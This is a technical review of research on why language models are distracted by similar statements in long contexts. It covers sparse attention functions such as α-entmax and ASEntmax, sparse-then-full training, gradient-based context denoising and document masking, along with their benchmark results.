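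The score is the number of statements that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model named L0 and L2 above, it would score 1/3. Sileo tested Llama 3 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on 200 examples per setting. Scores had already fallen badly at 128 statements (roughly 1,600 tokens), although all the models could almost perfectly find a single fact in at least 32,000 tokens of unrelated text. With 1,024 statements in the context, no model scored above 20% when the answer consisted of two statements. Scores were higher when sentences from Paul Graham's essays replaced the logical distractors, so the similarity of the distractors caused much of the loss.

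These models are all from 2024, and 128 statements may no longer be difficult for the best current models. The prompt also asked for an answer without any explanation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little in Sileo's early trials, but those trials didn't include models trained to reason at length.

Splitting attention between conflicting statements suits the task of finding a contradiction but not a lookup question. Suppose an attention head puts 0.5 of its weight on the sentence in which Tesla moves to Prague and 0.5 on the one in which he moves to Chicago. If the task is to find the contradiction, both sentences are evidence, so all of the head's attention is on evidence. If the task is to say where Tesla moved, and only Prague counts as correct, the Chicago sentence is a rival statement and only 0.5 of the attention is on evidence. In Liu's lookup task, rival statements like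 this caused most of the loss.

However, the model needs to give high weights to a few statements that may be far apart, either within one head or across several, rather than attend to everything equally. A head that spread its weight evenly over 128 statements would give the two relevant ones less than 0.02 in total. The wrong answers that Sileo examined typically shared words with the hypothesis without clearly contradicting it, which suggests that the models found related statements but couldn't tell which mattered. Sileo didn't measure attention, so we don't know whether the right statements received too little weight or the models failed to combine them.

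Attending to more of the context could help more in another version of the task, where Sileo hid the hypothesis at a random position among the statements and asked which lines contradict each other. The model is no longer told which claim to check. Even if only two lines are involved, there are 8,128 possible pairs among 128 lines and more than half a million among 1,024. A model with full attention can compare every pair directly. But this version was hard even when the other lines came from essays unrelated to the contradiction, so removing similar statements that compete with each other was not enough to make the models good at it.

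## Training methods and attention functions that narrow attention

If models make mistakes because they spread their attention over unhelpful text, building or training them to attend more narrowly should make them harder to distract. Some researchers have replaced softmax with a function that can give a token zero weight, and others have kept softmax and changed the training. But most of their tests use longer inputs, and a model that handles longer inputs well may still choose badly between two similar passages.

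### Why softmax never gives a weight of zero

Softmax gives every token some weight, because the exponential of a finite score is never zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weights approach the most even spread possible, measured by entropy, as the context grows without end. At realistic lengths, the amount of weight that relevant tokens lose depends on how far their scores exceed those of irrelevant tokens.

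They replace softmax with an existing function, α-entmax:

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, pᵢ is its weight, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. A token gets a weight of exactly zero if (α − 1)zᵢ is no greater than τ. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax. With α = 2, it becomes sparsemax, pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ).

Suppose a head scores four tokens: the evidence at 2, a competitor at 1.5, and two filler tokens at 0.5 and 0. If only the top two keep any weight, then (2 − τ) + (1.5 − τ) = 1, so τ is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Both filler scores are below 1.25, so the assumption was right. The table also shows what happens when the competitor scores higher. Weights are in the order evidence, competitor, filler, filler:

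| Competitor's score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.67, 0.05, 0.03 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

If we add 1,000 filler tokens with a score of 0 to the first row, the evidence's softmax weight falls from 0.51 to 0.007, while its sparsemax weight stays at 0.75. Sparsemax therefore prevents many weak distractors from diluting the evidence's weight. It doesn't help when a distractor scores as high as the evidence, because both functions give the two equal weight. When a distractor scores a full point higher, sparsemax gives the evidence zero weight, whereas softmax gives it a quarter.

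Vasylenko and colleagues use α = 1.5, which is less strict. A single token then takes all the weight only if it scores at least 2 points above every other token. The required lead shrinks as more tokens tie for the top score, and is 0.2 points when 100 tokens tie. In the Llama heads that Gao and colleagues measured, evidence tokens scored 2 to 3 points above hard distractors on average, so α-entmax might give most hard distractors zero weight if those scores carried over. But individual tokens can score far above their passage's average, and a model trained with a different attention function would learn different scores.

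### A temperature that the model learns

α-entmax can also drop too much. As in Ghaffari and colleagues' theory, the highest of many random scores stands further above the average as the context grows, and the threshold may then cut off tokens that the model needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply all the scores by

δ + β(log n)^γ

before they apply α-entmax, where *n* is the length of the context and δ is 1 in their experiments. The model computes β and γ separately for each token in each attention head. β is always positive, but γ can have either sign. With a positive γ, attention gets sharper as the context grows, and with a negative one it gets softer. They call this version ASEntmax.

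Changing the temperature of an already trained Llama model lowered its accuracy, but here the model learns the temperature along with its other weights. In a small test model, the heads learned clearly different temperature schedules, which is a reason not to use the same temperature for all of them.

### Results beyond the training length

Vasylenko and colleagues trained small decoder-only models on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. In their recall task, the model has to match several keys to the right values in a list of pairs. They also tested scaled softmax, which multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with log *n* but never gives a zero. These are the percentages of exact matches:

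| Attention function | 64 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0 | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Scaled softmax | 99.9 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| α-entmax | 100.0 | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

(The paper's discussion gives ASEntmax 96.4% at 16,384 tokens, which is its score on another task.)

α-entmax, which lacks the learned temperature, did worse than ordinary softmax at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, so the exact zeros don't fully explain ASEntmax's success. The zeros mattered more when the model had to reverse a sequence. At twice the training length, softmax and scaled softmax scored 0%, α-entmax 86.0% and ASEntmax 99.8%. The paper also reports very low scores for α-entmax on copying a sequence, but these are identical to its scores on reversing, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

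The researchers then trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. In two tasks from RULER, the models had to find one fact in a longer text. A few repeated sentences surround the fact in the easier task, and essays surround it in the harder one.

| Attention function | Easier, 2,000 tokens | Easier, 8,000 | Easier, 16,000 | Harder, 4,000 | Harder, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
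| Softmax | 99.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Scaled softmax | 99.8 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| α-entmax | 99.8 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

Scaling the scores helped much more than exact zeros did on the easier task, but exact zeros helped much more in predicting the next word of scientific papers. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity (lower is better) was 12.7 with softmax, 12.3 with scaled softmax, 10.1 with α-entmax and 10.0 with ASEntmax.

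All four models scored at least 99% on both RULER tasks within the training length and differed only on longer inputs. These tasks therefore measure how well each attention function works on inputs longer than those in training. They don't show whether zero attention weights make a model harder to distract within the training length, and the text around the fact is neutral filler. The recall task is closer to a test of hard distractors, because the other pairs have the same form as the right one. But the effect of those pairs can't be separated from that of length, and a key either matches exactly or doesn't, while a natural passage can match partly. Neither kind of test requires the model to choose between two values for the same key.

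### Sparse training followed by full attention

Shen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, keep softmax but apply it to fewer tokens. Their sparse attention divides the context into blocks of 16 tokens and averages the keys in each block. A token can attend only to the 16 blocks whose averages best match its query, or 256 tokens. Each training step uses either this sparse attention or full attention, with equal probability. Each layer also computes the output of the other type, and the training loss penalizes differences between the two outputs.

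They give a simple reason for expecting this to work. If δ is the share of full attention that falls on the blocks left out, the difference between the full and sparse outputs is at most

δ · (‖v‖ₘₐₓ + ‖h‖)

where ‖v‖ₘₐₓ is the length of the longest value vector left out and ‖h‖ is the length of the sparse output. The penalty rewards a model for making δ small, which means concentrating its attention on the selected blocks.

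Training with sparse attention alone had the opposite effect, leaving attention more spread out when full attention was switched on afterwards. Shen and colleagues compared SSA with MoBA, an earlier method that always uses sparse attention in training. Under full attention, the best-matching blocks received 53% of the attention in MoBA, 64% in a model trained only with full attention, and 71% in SSA. They argue that a block left out of the calculation gives no training signal, so the model gets less practice at giving irrelevant text a low score.

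This complicates a conclusion from *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025), which finds that sparse patterns fixed in advance generally only save computation, whereas certain patterns that depend on the input can improve learning. MoBA's blocks depend on the input too, and its results were poor. The table gives percentage scores for the three models, each with a billion parameters, when they use full attention:

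| Training | Short commonsense questions | Finding a fact at 16,000 tokens, before longer training | Finding a fact at 32,000 tokens, after it | LongBench, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 60.0 | 48.0 | 93.2 | 19.0 |
| MoBA | 58.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| SSA | 60.4 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 19.6 |

Sparse training helped a model that later used full attention, but only when the training also included full attention, and the gains on commonsense questions and LongBench were small. The commonsense scores are averages over five evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. After the longer training, which extended the models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, SSA was clearly worse at finding a fact in 32,000 tokens than the model trained only with full attention.

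Tests with smaller models suggest that the penalty matters more than sparse attention itself. Removing the penalty lowered the average commonsense score from 49.7 to 48.4, while a model that kept the penalty but always took its output from full attention scored 49.6. Shen and colleagues suggest that concentrated attention helps a model focus on informative tokens and ignore irrelevant ones. However, most of the commonsense questions are shorter than 1,024 tokens, and they had no added distractors.

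LongBench includes some hard distractors, the irrelevant passages in its HotpotQA questions. With attention limited to 1,024 tokens, SSA scored 7.1 on these questions and the fully trained model scored 5.8, but both scores are too low to mean much. The researchers also did not test the questions without the irrelevant passages. With the same limit, SSA's total over the 16 LongBench datasets was 25.8 points higher than the fully trained model's, but 24.5 of those points came from TREC, a question-classification test. The paper's main results do not include a separate test of rival statements.

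The benefit of narrowing attention may also shrink in larger models. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports that, among models trained with full attention, larger ones lose less performance when limited to attending to a few tokens. If large models already concentrate on the useful tokens, training them to do so would help less.

### Context denoising

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, do not change the attention function but try to teach the model which tokens matter. They started with a synthetic task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to work out a fact, such as that a person is in the bathroom, from a context of up to 64,000 tokens. The context contains supporting facts, misleading "interference facts", irrelevant documents and rare words.

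The model attended more to the supporting facts when it answered correctly and more to the interference facts when it answered incorrectly. In both cases it also attended a great deal to the irrelevant text, which counts against the idea that models fail because they attend to everything. As in Liu's lookup task, the link between attention and correct answers is only a correlation.

Because attention alone picked out so much irrelevant text, Tang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the size of its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the model's error on the correct answer. This score was much higher for both kinds of facts than for irrelevant text. Computing it takes too much memory for long contexts, and even eight large GPUs could handle only 12,000 tokens. They used the gradient of each token's input vector instead, and counted a token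 as critical if its gradient was at least as large as the average in the context.

Training then takes two steps. The program computes the gradients and shifts the input vectors of all non-critical tokens slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

new vector = old vector − gradient × learning rate × β

The second step trains the model on the altered input in the usual way. In a separate test, the shift alone raised attention on the critical tokens about tenfold. Tang and colleagues describe the shift as removing noise, but the gradient comes from the error on the correct answer, so the shift also pushes the model towards that answer. This could explain some of the increase in attention.

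On LongBench-E, a set of twelve real tasks, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 48.6 to 50.9, close to GPT-4o's 51.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same source data reached 48.7. Most of the method's gain came from code tasks, where the score rose by 8.4 points. On questions about several documents, where distractors should matter most, the score rose by only 0.9 points to 46.0, compared with 60.9 for GPT-4o.

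On BABILong, the test that Arjmandi also used, the model gained 4.8 points at 4,000 tokens and 3.4 points at 128,000. These gains don't look like the effect of removing noise either, because we would then expect the method to help more when there is more irrelevant text.

### Two earlier attempts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, paired each long training example with a copy that kept only the relevant passages and replaced the rest with mask tokens. They trained Mistral-7B on both versions and added an objective that made the model's final vectors for the two versions similar to each other and different from those for other examples.

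They tested it on 500 questions from Natural Questions, each with one evidence document among distractors from a search system. The table shows exact-match scores by the total number of documents:

| Training | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| Focused | 52.4 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 | 43.4 |

Focused training helped at every length, although several of the differences are small for a test of 500 questions. The model still lost 9.0 points between 10 and 50 documents, compared with 11.6 after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues also show attention for one question with ten documents. After ordinary training, attention was spread over the evidence document and the distractors, and after focused training it fell on the evidence document. This fits the idea behind the method, but it is only one example.

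*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examines how attention between unrelated documents affects pre-training. To save computation, developers usually join such documents into one long training sequence. With an ordinary causal mask, a token in the second document can attend to the first, which rarely helps to predict the next word. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters this way and others with a mask that blocked attention between documents. Blocking it slowed training by about 4%.

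They then put a random 256-token document in front of another and measured how much attention the models gave to the first document while processing the second. Models trained with the ordinary mask still gave the first document about half of their attention 256 tokens into the second. The models trained on separate documents gave it less. Some of this attention may be harmless, because transformers often put a lot of weight on the first token of a sequence, which here belonged to the irrelevant document.

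With training sequences of 8,192 tokens, keeping documents apart raised accuracy on SQuAD from 32.8% to 41.3% and on HotpotQA from 10.5% to 12.6%. But it also raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 10.9% to 15.1% when the models were given no passages. The models had become better at remembering facts as well as at using a context, so less distraction explains at most part of the gains.

Zhao and colleagues trained another group of models with the ordinary mask, but filled each training sequence with similar documents instead of random ones. These models also attended less to irrelevant text than those trained on random mixtures, and their HotpotQA score rose to 14.5%. As with Laya's training on long documents, the choice of training text can narrow a model's attention without restricting what it can attend to.

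### Two sides of a conflict

A model that gives some tokens no weight could lose one side of a contradiction. In the four-token example, sparsemax gave the lower-scoring statement zero weight once the gap between the two scores reached one point. This is a problem if the question has a clear rule, such as "believe the newer source", and the newer statement gets the lower score. Another head or a later layer might still use that statement, so a zero in one head doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

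The interference facts in Tang and colleagues' task could show how denoising affects such choices. But their detection method counts both supporting and interference facts as critical, so the training may strengthen the model's attention to both. The main results show how well the method finds these tokens, but not whether the trained model is better at telling supporting facts from interference facts. Li and colleagues' training with altered and irrelevant passages improved both abilities, but it wasn't designed to narrow attention, and they didn't measure whether it did.

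More direct evidence comes from limiting attention in a finished model. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tests Qwen3.5-4B on RULER with about 512,000 tokens. The table compares full attention with the strictest limit, a thirty-second of the context length, in percent:

| Task | Full attention | Limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact in unrelated text (three versions) | 100.0 | 99.0–100.0 |
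| Find one fact among statements of the same form | 99.0 | 76.7 |
| The same with random identifiers | 96.0 | 82.7 |
| List every value given for one key | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Narrowing attention barely hurt performance when the surrounding text was unrelated, but hurt it considerably when the text contained hard distractors. We would expect the opposite if spread attention were the main cause of distraction. This is probably because the program selects which blocks to keep by a rough match with the query, and can leave out the right one when thousands of statements look alike. A model trained with this limit might do better.

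Listing every value resembles handling a conflict within the context, because several statements give different values for the same key. The model found nearly all of them, so discarding most of the context doesn't necessarily remove one side of a conflict. But the statements were surrounded by unrelated essays, and the model had to report every value rather than decide which to believe. Among thousands of similar statements, the program might leave out one of the values, just as it sometimes left out the single fact.
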